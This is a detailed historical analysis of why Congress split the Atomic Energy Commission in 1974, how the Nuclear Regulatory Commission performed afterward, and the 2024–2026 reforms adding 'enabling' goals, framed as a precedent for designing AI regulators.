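# The Creation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from the Split of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Its Use as a Precedent for AI Regulators

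## Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US agency that licenses civilian nuclear power plants and enforces safety rules at them. It opened on January 19, 1975, as one of two successors to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated that industry's safety. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and gave its weapons and development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The usual explanation for the split is that an agency cannot police an industry it also promotes. People designing AI regulators now cite the split for that reason, so the accuracy of this explanation matters to their work.

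### One agency with two duties

Congress set up the AEC in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. Private companies had no right to use the technology commercially, an arrangement the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls "a virtual government monopoly" in a short history of its origins. Five commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, ran the agency by majority vote, and contractors did most of the work. In 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees, while its contractors had some 135,000 (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

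The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and own reactors under AEC licenses. It also gave the AEC a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. These duties conflicted in routine decisions because extra safety requirements usually added cost or delay to plants the AEC wanted utilities to order. In *Controlling the Atom* (1984), an NRC-sponsored history, Mazuzan and Walker find that the AEC persistently tried to protect the public adequately without making rules so strict that they would hold the industry back. Regulation was also the smallest of the AEC's jobs. According to Walker, weapons and promotion took most of its attention and resources.

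Outside supervision did little to correct the AEC's emphasis on promoting nuclear power over regulating it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had jurisdiction over every atomic energy bill in both houses, and Congress usually accepted its recommendations. The committee's leading members strongly supported civilian nuclear power and often thought the AEC was developing it too slowly.

Licensing a reactor took two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit with a preliminary design and an analysis of possible accidents at the chosen site. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, both reviewed the application. Once the plant was nearly complete, the company had to submit its final design and get a separate operating license. The AEC let companies start building while safety questions were still open, reasoning that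 it could refuse the operating license later, though by then the company would have spent most of the money.

### The Fermi permit, 1956

The weakness of that theory showed almost at once. In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. Cisler planned to name it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The reactor would be a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, and would be cooled by liquid sodium. The AEC's only experience with the type was EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho whose core had partly melted in November 1955. For reasons nobody had fully established, EBR-I had shown a positive temperature coefficient, meaning that its power rose as the core heated up, which heated the core further.

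According to Mazuzan and Walker, a physicist on the company's team described three hypothetical accidents to an ACRS subcommittee. He calculated that the first would release as much energy as five tons of TNT, but he had no figure yet for the other two. On June 6, 1956, the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the AEC's general manager that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at this site "without public hazard." The committee asked for a larger program of experiments and for results from EBR-II, a closer prototype that was still being designed.

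The members disagreed about how much the experiments would settle. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee, put his confidence at about 95 percent, while some colleagues put theirs as low as 50. Brooks told the AEC's staff that the committee's job was to be conservative, and that the commissioners had to decide what probability of an accident they would accept.

The public learned of this by accident. On June 28 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, defended the pace of reactor development before a hostile House appropriations subcommittee. He said the company would break ground on August 8 and that he meant to be there, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who was arguing for more research money, read the ACRS's conclusions into the record. Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee, demanded the letter itself. Harold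 Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, opposed releasing it while the application was pending, and the general manager warned that the precedent would damage the agency's regulatory work. The AEC offered to show the Joint Committee the letter in confidence, but Anderson refused.

The commissioners granted the construction permit on August 4, over Murray's dissent, on the condition that the company prove the reactor safe before operating it. Labor unions led by the United Auto Workers challenged the decision, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the AEC's right to put off the final safety finding until it decided whether to let the reactor operate.

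The commissioners can fairly be defended on the grounds that they had not licensed anyone to run a reactor, and that Brooks had told their staff the choice of risk belonged to the commissioners. Their process is harder to defend. Three weeks after the experts reported their doubts, and with the permit still undecided, the chairman announced that he would attend the groundbreaking. The agency then tried to keep the experts' report from the people who would live near the plant. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium. No dangerous amount of radiation escaped the plant, so the accident does not clearly vindicate either side. But Brooks had warned in 1956 that the surprises in a new technology could come from "apparently trivial detail."

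### Repairs inside the agency

In 1957 Congress responded to the Fermi dispute by writing the ACRS into law, making its reports on license applications public, and requiring a public hearing on each application. In 1961 the AEC itself moved regulation from the general manager, who was also in charge of development, to a new Director of Regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. In 1963 it moved the regulatory staff into separate premises.

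These steps separated the staffs, but the same five commissioners still decided both how hard to push nuclear power and how strictly to regulate it. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), argued that the commissioners needed a Director of Regulation because development took up so much of their time. It called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side. The division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees and one laboratory worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities as a whole were worth $9.7 billion.

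The committee's budget table gives a less one-sided picture than its language does. Regulation received $9 million in 1969, or 3.8 percent of the AEC's combined spending on regulating and developing civilian reactors. By 1974 it received $54 million, or 14 percent. Over the same years, the number of plants running, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247. Money for regulation therefore grew faster than the number of plants, though it started from a very low base and the plants were getting much larger. The regulatory division still lacked research of its own, and this caused the AEC's worst public embarrassment.

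### The emergency cooling hearings, 1972–73

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces enough heat to melt it. An emergency core cooling system is supposed to flood the core before that happens. As utilities ordered bigger reactors in the late 1960s, the AEC's experts could no longer be sure that the containment building would hold after a full meltdown, so the case for a plant's safety came to depend heavily on the emergency cooling system.

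In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small mock-up with electrically heated rods. Steam swept much of the emergency water out through the break before it could reach the core. The mock-up differed from a real reactor in important ways, and the AEC's regulatory staff did not think the result proved that full-size systems would fail. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria, including a limit of 2,300°F on the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Opponents of individual plants challenged the criteria at one licensing hearing after another, so the AEC decided to settle the dispute in a single national hearing. It opened in January 1972, ran into 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

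The AEC expected to defend its criteria against outsiders, the most effective of whom were Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the most damaging testimony came from researchers whose work the AEC paid for, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Idaho test station. Under cross-examination, they said that the evidence did not support the confidence built into the criteria. They doubted, for example, that anyone could yet predict how far swelling fuel rods would block the water. Internal memoranda showed that some of the regulatory staff had shared such doubts before the AEC adopted the interim rules.

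The regulators did not control the safety research they depended on. The AEC's reactor development division set the research budget, and its director, Milton Shaw, cared most about the breeder program. The regulators therefore had to write rules using results from experiments that officials with a different mission had chosen to fund. Critics usually described the AEC's conflict of interest in more general terms, but this arrangement could lead to lenient rules without anyone ordering the regulators to be lenient.

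The commissioners issued final criteria at the end of December 1973, lowering the temperature ceiling to 2,200°F and requiring more cautious assumptions in the calculations. The hearing made the rules stricter, which shows that the old agency could correct itself under pressure, but it took outside opponents with the power to cross-examine to bring the disagreement into the open. Dixy Lee Ray, who became chairman in 1973, took safety research away from Shaw's division that year, but the research office stayed on the development side of the agency.

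### From a natural resources department to a nuclear regulator

The bill that ended the AEC began as a plan to reorganize the government, not as a response to any of this. In March 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress to merge several departments and most of the government's energy programs into a Department of Natural Resources. According to the Senate committee's history of the proposal, the new department would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research, while the AEC kept its other work, including regulation. Congress did not act on the plan.

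On June 29, 1973, Nixon proposed a quite different plan. It would have made the AEC's laboratories and development programs the core of ERDA, an agency for research on every kind of energy, and moved licensing to a separate Nuclear Energy Commission. By then the AEC itself was asking for the separation. The plan was still tied to a contentious reorganization of the Interior Department and might have stalled too. But in October Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States, and on November 7 Nixon asked Congress on national television to consider the energy research agency separately and approve it that session.

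Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, introduced the House bill, H.R. 11510, eight days later. He was an unlikely person to break up the AEC, since he had championed nuclear power for decades and still sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose 1974 membership list includes him. He also chaired the House committee in charge of government reorganization. The House passed his bill about a month later, on December 19, by 355 votes to 25, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls.

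The Senate took longer than the House and made more changes to the bill. Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, held seven days of hearings between December 1973 and March 1974 and heard from both AEC officials and critics, including Daniel Ford. The bill as introduced would have done little more than rename the regulator. The sitting AEC commissioners would have moved to the new agency without new Senate confirmation, and the regulatory division would have kept its structure. Ribicoff's subcommittee added a research office, a separate bureau for protecting nuclear materials from theft, a requirement of political balance among the commissioners, and penalties for companies that failed to report defects. The subcommittee approved the bill 5–0 and the full committee 10–0.

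The Senate passed its version in August. On October 8, 1974, Holifield filed the compromise between the two chambers in the House of Representatives' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The House accepted it the next day by 372 to 1, according to Voteview, and President Gerald Ford signed it on October 11.

### How much of it was the conflict of interest?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* says that by 1974 criticism of the AEC's regulation had grown so strong "that Congress decided to abolish the agency." But the documents from 1974 put energy research first. The Senate committee's report opened with the government's "fragmented and uncoordinated" energy research and called the separation of regulation from promotion an additional purpose. The budget office's memorandum in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) file also listed consolidating research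 ahead of the separation, which it described as "a reform long sought by many groups."

The sequence of proposals is better evidence of why the AEC was split than the order in which officials listed their purposes. Critics had complained for years that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Fermi dispute was already fifteen years old when Nixon's 1971 plan left those roles together. Nixon proposed separating them only when his administration wanted the AEC's laboratories for a general energy agency, which required a decision about where to put the 1,400 regulators. The oil embargo then made the reorganization more urgent.

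The push for energy research does not fully explain the split, however. The administration could have moved the entire AEC into ERDA, including its regulators, and a bill written only for speed would probably have done so. Congress instead included a finding in the statute that separation was in the public interest. The Senate's additions also addressed the complaints from the cooling hearings fairly closely. The committee wrote that the new regulator needed its own research staff "to complete the separation of nuclear regulation from development."

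Fear of bias also shaped the other half of the bill. Environmental groups worried that ERDA, which would get most of its staff and money from the AEC, would favor nuclear power over solar energy or conservation. The committee responded by declaring that no technology should receive unwarranted priority and by setting a minimum share of funding for each civilian program.

Apart from concerns about the regulator's independence, the committee wanted a stronger regulator because it would oversee a much larger industry. The AEC expected the number of reactors to grow from 43 to 1,000 by the year 2000, bringing hundreds of thousands of pounds of plutonium a year. One of its own internal studies had found the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate."

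The most plausible explanation is that the energy crisis led Congress to abolish the AEC when it did, and the AEC's conflict of interest led Congress to replace it with two agencies. This combination also helps explain the lopsided votes, because supporters of nuclear power could vote for more energy research and more credible licensing, while critics could vote for a tougher regulator. Wellock and Boyle, the official historians of the two successor agencies, also lean toward several causes. Their book *Atomic Fission* (2025) is the first detailed account of the Act's passage, and Boyle told the Department of Energy (2025) that it highlights "the various factors" behind the abolition.

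### What the Act set up

The Senate Committee on Government Operations counted 5,988 permanent AEC positions that would move to ERDA, while the White House budget office expected the NRC to have about 1,900 employees. The gap in funding was far wider. For fiscal year 1975, the budget office expected ERDA to have $4,193 million, including its non-nuclear programs, and the NRC about $140 million.

The Act gave the NRC three main offices, which handled reactor licensing, nuclear materials and their protection, and research. Congress created the research office in direct response to the problems exposed by the cooling hearings. The office's independence was limited because most of the staff it inherited were managers who commissioned experiments from outside laboratories, which now belonged to ERDA. But the NRC would choose the research questions and control the budget, which was about $53 million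 in the first year according to the Senate committee's figures. Congress dropped the Senate's plan to make the NRC carry out technical studies for citizen groups opposing a license, but kept the requirement that companies report defects.

The separation did not extend to the weapons program. The NRC received authority over civilian reactors and materials, along with certain ERDA demonstration reactors and waste sites. ERDA supervised the safety of its own weapons plants, as the AEC had done, and had an internal office inspect them.

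The NRC is legally an independent commission, a multi-member agency outside the cabinet departments that Congress designed to be shielded from day-to-day presidential control. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, a rule known as for-cause protection, though this protection had lost much of its force by 2025. The AEC had also had five members, five-year terms and the same grounds for removal. Congress added the limit on party membership, but the larger change was that the commissioners were now responsible only for regulation.

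Congress left the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 in force, and the NRC still issues licenses under it. The act's opening sections set a policy of developing atomic energy to contribute as much as possible to the general welfare, subject to the needs of national defense. They also call for a program to encourage wide participation in peaceful uses, as far as defense and public health and safety allow. In 1974 Congress transferred the programs that served those aims to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), but it did not repeal the aims or specify how much weight a regulator with no promotional programs should give them.

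## What the separation changed: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 1975 to 2023

Most of the NRC's first employees came from the AEC's regulatory division, and they kept reviewing the same kinds of applications under the same licensing law. The main difference was that their superiors no longer ran a reactor development program. If the AEC's conflict of interest had been the main cause of weak regulation, the NRC should soon have regulated more strictly. Investigators were able to check whether it had after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

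### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. For more than two hours the operators did not realize the reactor was losing coolant, and part of the core melted. The accident remains the most serious at a US commercial nuclear plant. President Jimmy Carter appointed twelve people, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* came out that October and examined the regulator as well as the plant.

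It found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that overall safety had not come first. One NRC commissioner described the agency as still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry." Some decisions in the report fit that description. When a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC's staff labeled it "generic," which let them license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the ACRS recommended further study of possible accidents before the second Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. The staff called the question generic, and the reactor got its operating license two years later with the question still open. As early as 1975, the NRC had also considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents, but industry opposition delayed the requirement.

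The NRC had also kept the two-step licensing process behind the Fermi dispute, and the Kemeny Commission warned that the money already committed to a plant could make reviewers reluctant to order major changes.

Other failures had little to do with favoring the industry. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut off emergency cooling water during an incident, the same mistake operators later made at Three Mile Island. An NRC publication listed the incident as a valve malfunction and left out what the operators had done. An NRC inspector raised the problem in 1978, made no progress for about five months, and then went directly to two of the commissioners. They took the complaint seriously, but the meeting was only a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

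The NRC could have missed that warning even without any sympathy for the industry, because it had no systematic way of learning from operating experience and its offices rarely shared information. There is some evidence that a promotional attitude survived, but less of it: one commissioner's opinion and a handful of decisions that kept licensing moving or saved companies money. The 1974 Act removed the regulators' promotional duties but did not change their habits or improve their management.

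### One administrator or five commissioners

The investigators put much of the blame on the NRC's leadership. The five commissioners had delegated most of their judicial work on licenses to an appeal board, and to stay impartial they had adopted unnecessarily strict rules against private contact with the parties. They had also stayed out of managing the agency. The Kemeny Commission's *Commission Recommendations* therefore called for replacing the five-member body with a new independent agency in the executive branch, run by a single administrator serving a long term that did not coincide with the president's. Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona and a member of the investigation, called the NRC "a headless agency" and said that "running a debating society" was no way to run nuclear safety.

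City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, quoted Babbitt in 2025 to argue for abolishing the NRC. The article proposed an administrator who would report to the Secretary of Energy, whose department inherited the AEC's development work. But the Kemeny Commission wanted the agency to stay independent under a stronger executive, so its report offers little support for undoing the separation.

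Carter's 1980 reorganization plan kept the five commissioners and gave their chairman more power. In its testimony *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, described the NRC's first five years as complacent and said that any plan to keep the commission should strengthen the chairman. An explanation of the plan in the NRC's files said the common theme of three studies was a failure of "unified leadership."

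Under the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), the chairman became the NRC's principal executive officer and took sole charge in an emergency at a licensed plant. The executive director now reported to the chairman, and the heads of reactor regulation, nuclear materials and research reported to the executive director instead of to all five commissioners. The full commission kept control of policy, rulemaking and license adjudication. In May, Carter (1980) amended the plan to give the commissioners a say in four more senior appointments. The plan also let any employee take a critical safety problem straight to the commissioners, a route the Davis-Besse inspector had needed. It did not change the NRC's independence or licensing law, or give the agency promotional duties.

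Wellock and Boyle end their history in the early 1980s, when the NRC and the Department of Energy both survived efforts to dismantle them. Carter's plan had set aside the proposal to abolish the NRC's commissioners. His successor, Ronald Reagan, proposed dividing the Department of Energy between the Interior and Commerce departments in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1981), but Congress never did so. The Reagan administration also drafted a licensing bill for the NRC. John Roberts told the White House counsel in *Draft Legislation Re: Nuclear Licensing and Regulatory Reform* (1983) that the bill would allow advance approval of standard designs and a single license to build and operate a plant. The NRC had already sent Congress a similar bill. Neither passed, and in 1989 the NRC introduced a combined license through its own rules. By then the debate had shifted from who should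 regulate nuclear power to how slowly the regulator worked.

The NRC became stricter after Three Mile Island. It stopped issuing operating licenses for about ten months and required approved evacuation plans before it would license a plant. But the accident prompted these changes, four years after the agency became independent. Later tightening also often came in response to incidents. In 2002, for example, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid of the reactor vessel, and an NRC task force then recommended better corrosion inspections, according to the NRC's timeline. No later accident at a US plant has been as serious as Three Mile Island. That record is consistent with better regulation, but it cannot show how much the separation contributed.

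### The licensing record

Critics of the NRC today usually say that it regulates too strictly. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accuses the agency of "throttling nuclear power development." According to the order, the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but the NRC has authorized only a fraction of that number since, and only two of those have entered commercial operation.

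The totals are close to the NRC's own, but dividing them at 1978 is misleading because the NRC opened in January 1975. The NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* lists 46 construction permits from 1975 through 1978, against 49 in the AEC's last four years. The NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* shows that 19 reactors still licensed to operate in 2024 got their construction permits between August 1975 and January 1978, so the NRC authorized at least 19 of the order's 133 reactors. The NRC also issued full-power operating licenses for nearly 70 reactors, and the number of operable reactors rose from 55 in 1974 to 112 in 1990.

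Utilities had ordered most of those reactors before the NRC existed, so these numbers do not rule out that the NRC was at fault. New orders are a better measure of whether utilities still wanted to build. The table lists the NRC's count of permits alongside the orders and cancellations reported in *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency.

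| Year | Construction permits issued | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 8 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 14 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 23 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Reactor orders collapsed in the NRC's first year, but this is weak evidence against the agency because utilities were already retreating before it opened. They had deferred 70 reactors by the end of September 1974, before Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Georgia Power also cancelled Vogtle 3 and 4 that year, although the NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* shows that they had construction permits. The executive order counts only two reactors as NRC successes, and both are later ones on the same site, also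 named Vogtle 3 and 4.

The NRC did not permit the construction of any new reactors between 1979 and 2012, and then issued 14 combined licenses by 2018. Only the two licenses at Vogtle have led to operating reactors. Duke Energy, for instance, received licenses for two reactors in South Carolina in December 2016 and cancelled the reactors nine months later. A refusal to license cannot explain why the other 12 licenses did not lead to operating reactors, though the cost of meeting the NRC's requirements might have contributed.

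### Why utilities stopped building

The Energy Information Administration asked why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982. Utilities, which could give more than one reason, cited lower forecasts of electricity demand for 52 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, and regulatory change and uncertainty for 37 or 38 (the study's text and table differ by one). They did not cite regulation as the only reason for any cancellation.

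The demand forecasts support them. Until 1972, utilities expected peak demand to grow by roughly 7 percent a year or more, enough to double in about a decade. By 1982, the regional forecasts had fallen to between 1.8 and 4.2 percent. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility with no shortage of capital, could not justify finishing at least four reactors because it would not need them for so long. Private utilities also had trouble financing reactors. They had raised about 30 percent of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and needed 53 percent by 1980, after the 1973 oil embargo and the recession that followed had sharply raised inflation and interest rates, as GAO noted in 1989. Even Reagan, who wanted more reactors, conceded in a policy statement archived by the American Presidency Project that fixing regulation would do little good if utilities could not raise capital.

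Counting the reasons utilities reported probably understates regulation's role. The study itself noted that new rules could lengthen construction and raise costs, and that the utility might then report a financing problem. It also found that utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units over the same years, so weak demand did not affect every kind of plant equally. Nuclear plants cost more and took longer to build, which made them riskier when demand forecasts fell, and regulation was one reason for the long construction times.

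Research on construction costs has the same difficulty. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) used five decades of data and found that later plants of a given type cost more than the first ones. "Soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labor, contributed over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* summarized the work as finding that changes in safety rules could account for some of the excess. But soft costs and regulation overlap. If a rule changes halfway through construction and workers have to replace finished pipes, part of the expense is counted as labor and supervision. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* describes such rework in the 1970s and 1980s but still concludes that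 the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of management and design.

The Three Mile Island accident does not support the simple version of the claim either. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, accepts that the rules introduced after the accident raised costs and delayed some plants, but notes that costs were already rising fast and orders had nearly stopped before it. The comparison with the AEC years is also less fair than it looks. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) attributes the earlier boom partly to rapid growth in demand and to the fixed prices that General Electric and Westinghouse offered from 1963, which reduced buyers' uncertainty.

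The evidence therefore does not support the claim that the NRC ended the nuclear boom. It is more plausible that the agency's requirements helped keep nuclear power too expensive for the industry to recover. City Journal gives the example of NuScale, which spent nine years and more than $500 million getting its small reactor design certified, a heavy burden for a new company. But competition also mattered. Brookings' *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* cites an MIT analysis in which reactors built in four or five years, at three-quarters of the usual construction cost, would only just compete with expensive natural gas. Nobody has shown how much cheaper US reactors would have been under a different regulator with an equally good safety record.

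### The case for putting the duties back together

Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, thinks the separation itself was the mistake. He argues that regulating a useful but dangerous technology means balancing harm against benefit. A regulator responsible only for safety is held accountable for accidents, but not for the electricity people go without or the deaths from coal plants that run instead. If that regulator also has the final say on what gets built, he says, the result is "guaranteed stagnation." Devanney would prefer to let the market find the balance through a fixed compensation scheme. Failing that, he wants one agency to be responsible for both providing the power and deciding how safe it must be.

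The asymmetry he describes is real, and separation does not correct it. By his argument, a regulator would become too cautious once it lost its promotional duties, but the NRC did not at first. Between 1975 and 1979 it issued permits at nearly the AEC's pace, and the Kemeny Commission faulted it for leaving safety problems unsolved. The AEC's emergency cooling research, which its reactor developers controlled, shows the opposite danger, that an agency with promotional duties will not be cautious enough.

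Devanney's best example is France. In the 1970s its nuclear safety service was part of the Ministry of Industry, and by his account the state utility, Électricité de France, effectively set its own standards. France built a large fleet of reactors that, he says, has harmed no member of the public, and it created a fully independent regulator only in 2006. If he is right, a country can build reactors quickly and safely without a separate regulator. This does not show that the lack of one was the reason for France's success, because France also had a single state utility, whereas private companies were building 88 of the 100 reactors that US utilities cancelled. France is also not evidence that separation stops construction, since by Devanney's account it had nearly finished replacing fossil fuels before it separated the regulator.

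Japan makes the argument harder to sustain. Until 2011 its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry responsible for the country's energy supply. Devanney counts this as a success too, citing some 60 reactors built in less than four years each on average. In March 2011, a tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Japan then set up an independent regulator, whose head has said that the debate over whether to use nuclear power should not influence it. Devanney objects that this regulator ignores the cost of keeping usable plants closed. But the new regulator was created so soon after the accident that the slow restarts could reflect public fear and stricter earthquake rules as much as the change of ministry.

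France and Japan had similar arrangements and very different outcomes, while the United States had its worst accident under a separate regulator. Serious accidents are so rare that the records of three countries are not enough to establish which arrangement is safer, and even a lax regulator could go decades without one. The Fukushima disaster happened under a regulator inside an industry ministry. Showing that the regulator's place in the ministry caused the disaster would take evidence about particular decisions, such as which tsunami warnings its officials received and why they did not act on them.

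## The ADVANCE Act and the executive orders of 2025: enabling goals return

The complaint that a regulator responsible only for safety will be too cautious has shaped federal policy since 2024. In two years, Congress and President Trump gave the NRC new goals and deadlines, the White House took closer control of it, and the Department of Energy gained a role in judging whether commercial reactors are safe. Some of these changes go further than others toward restoring the AEC's dual mandate.

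### From "adequate protection" to "enabling"

The ADVANCE Act (Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy) passed with large majorities from both parties, and President Joe Biden signed it in July 2024. Much of it deals with money and staffing. For example, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a study of past and present NRC reforms, developers of advanced reactors now pay the NRC $148 per hour of staff time, less than half the usual rate.

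Section 501 of the Act gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to license and regulate in a manner that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. *Mission Alignment* (2025), an NRC report to Congress, quotes the Act's condition that the statement stay consistent with the policies of the 1954 and 1974 Acts, including "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. Section 501 therefore added a mild enabling goal while leaving both the legal safety standard and the 1974 separation in place.

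The commissioners approved a new mission statement on January 24, 2025, writing their own text rather than using one of the staff's options. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* printed the new and old statements together, and their main phrases compare as follows.

| | Old statement | Statement of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NRC does | "licenses and regulates the nation's civilian use of radioactive materials" | works by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology |
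| Public safety | "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety" | "protects public health and safety" |
| Wider aims | promote the common defense and security, protect the environment | advance the common defense and security, "for the benefit of society and the environment" |

Under the new statement, the NRC protects the public by enabling nuclear power, which is odd, since helping a company build a reactor does not protect anyone from it. The statement also goes further than Congress required. Congress had asked the agency not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, but David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, said in an NRC release (2025) that Congress had directed it "to be an enabler to nuclear technologies." Four months later, Trump's Executive Order 14300, printed in the Federal Register, required the mission to include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring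 reactor safety," and attributed this to Congress too. The order also directed the NRC to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits in licensing decisions.

Before the Act passed, Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *“ADVANCE Act” Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety* (2024) that the change would direct the NRC to enforce only the bare minimum at every facility. His objection is strongest for useful precautions that go beyond adequate protection, because a company can now call them unnecessary limits.

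In its published options for the new statement, the NRC contended that it lacked authority to consider public benefits in its decisions. *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, argues that the NRC has had both the authority and the duty to do so since its creation. The 1954 Act's surviving policy of developing atomic energy for the general welfare gives this reading some support. But a regulator can weigh benefits when deciding how much extra safety to require without being responsible for the industry's growth.

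In its guidance, the NRC calls safety and security the "North Star" for every decision and asks staff to consider what can go right as well as what can go wrong. The agency is adding performance indicators for timeliness and revising individual performance plans to match. These changes may affect reviewers more than the mission statement does, because the indicators show a late decision immediately, while a missed hazard may take decades to appear.

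Section 501 does not recreate the dual mandate, because the NRC still has no development programs of its own. The executive order comes closer, because it sets a policy of expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050 and directs the NRC to be guided by that policy when it rewrites its safety rules. This production target is a promotional aim, although the order also lists maintaining the country's reputation for nuclear safety.

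### Deadlines and a rewritten rulebook

Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and at most one year to decide whether an existing reactor may continue operating. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. The NRC may pause a deadline only when the applicant is at fault. The order also calls for staff cuts, but it lets the offices that license new reactors grow.

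Trump also ordered the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards. The agency uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of harm rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is safe. It therefore requires plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," even below the legal limits. In the order, Trump called both ideas flawed and asked the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

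Critics of the model point out that the evidence of harm below about 100 millisieverts is inconclusive. Guerra and Khlaaf defend it in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They note that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the alternatives and kept the model because the alternatives lack robust human data at low doses. In 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon it. The uncertainty justifies studying the question again, but not a president declaring the answer before the regulator does.

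The order required the NRC to propose a "wholesale revision" of its rules within nine months, by late February 2026, and to finish it within 18 months, by November 23. The agency started more than 25 rulemakings but missed the first deadline for several important ones. It proposed special licensing rules for microreactors on May 1 and a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, oversight and siting on July 1 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It was still announcing a broad proposal on licensing and oversight on September 11, according to Newsroom America, a news site that carries the agency's releases.

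The NRC appears to have missed the November deadline too, since it had not announced final versions of these broad proposals by early December. It did finish some narrower rules. In November 2025 it repealed several procedural rules it considered redundant or inconsistent with statute, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) explains. Its first major change to the reactor regulations under the order came in October 2026 and covered designs that other departments had already authorized.

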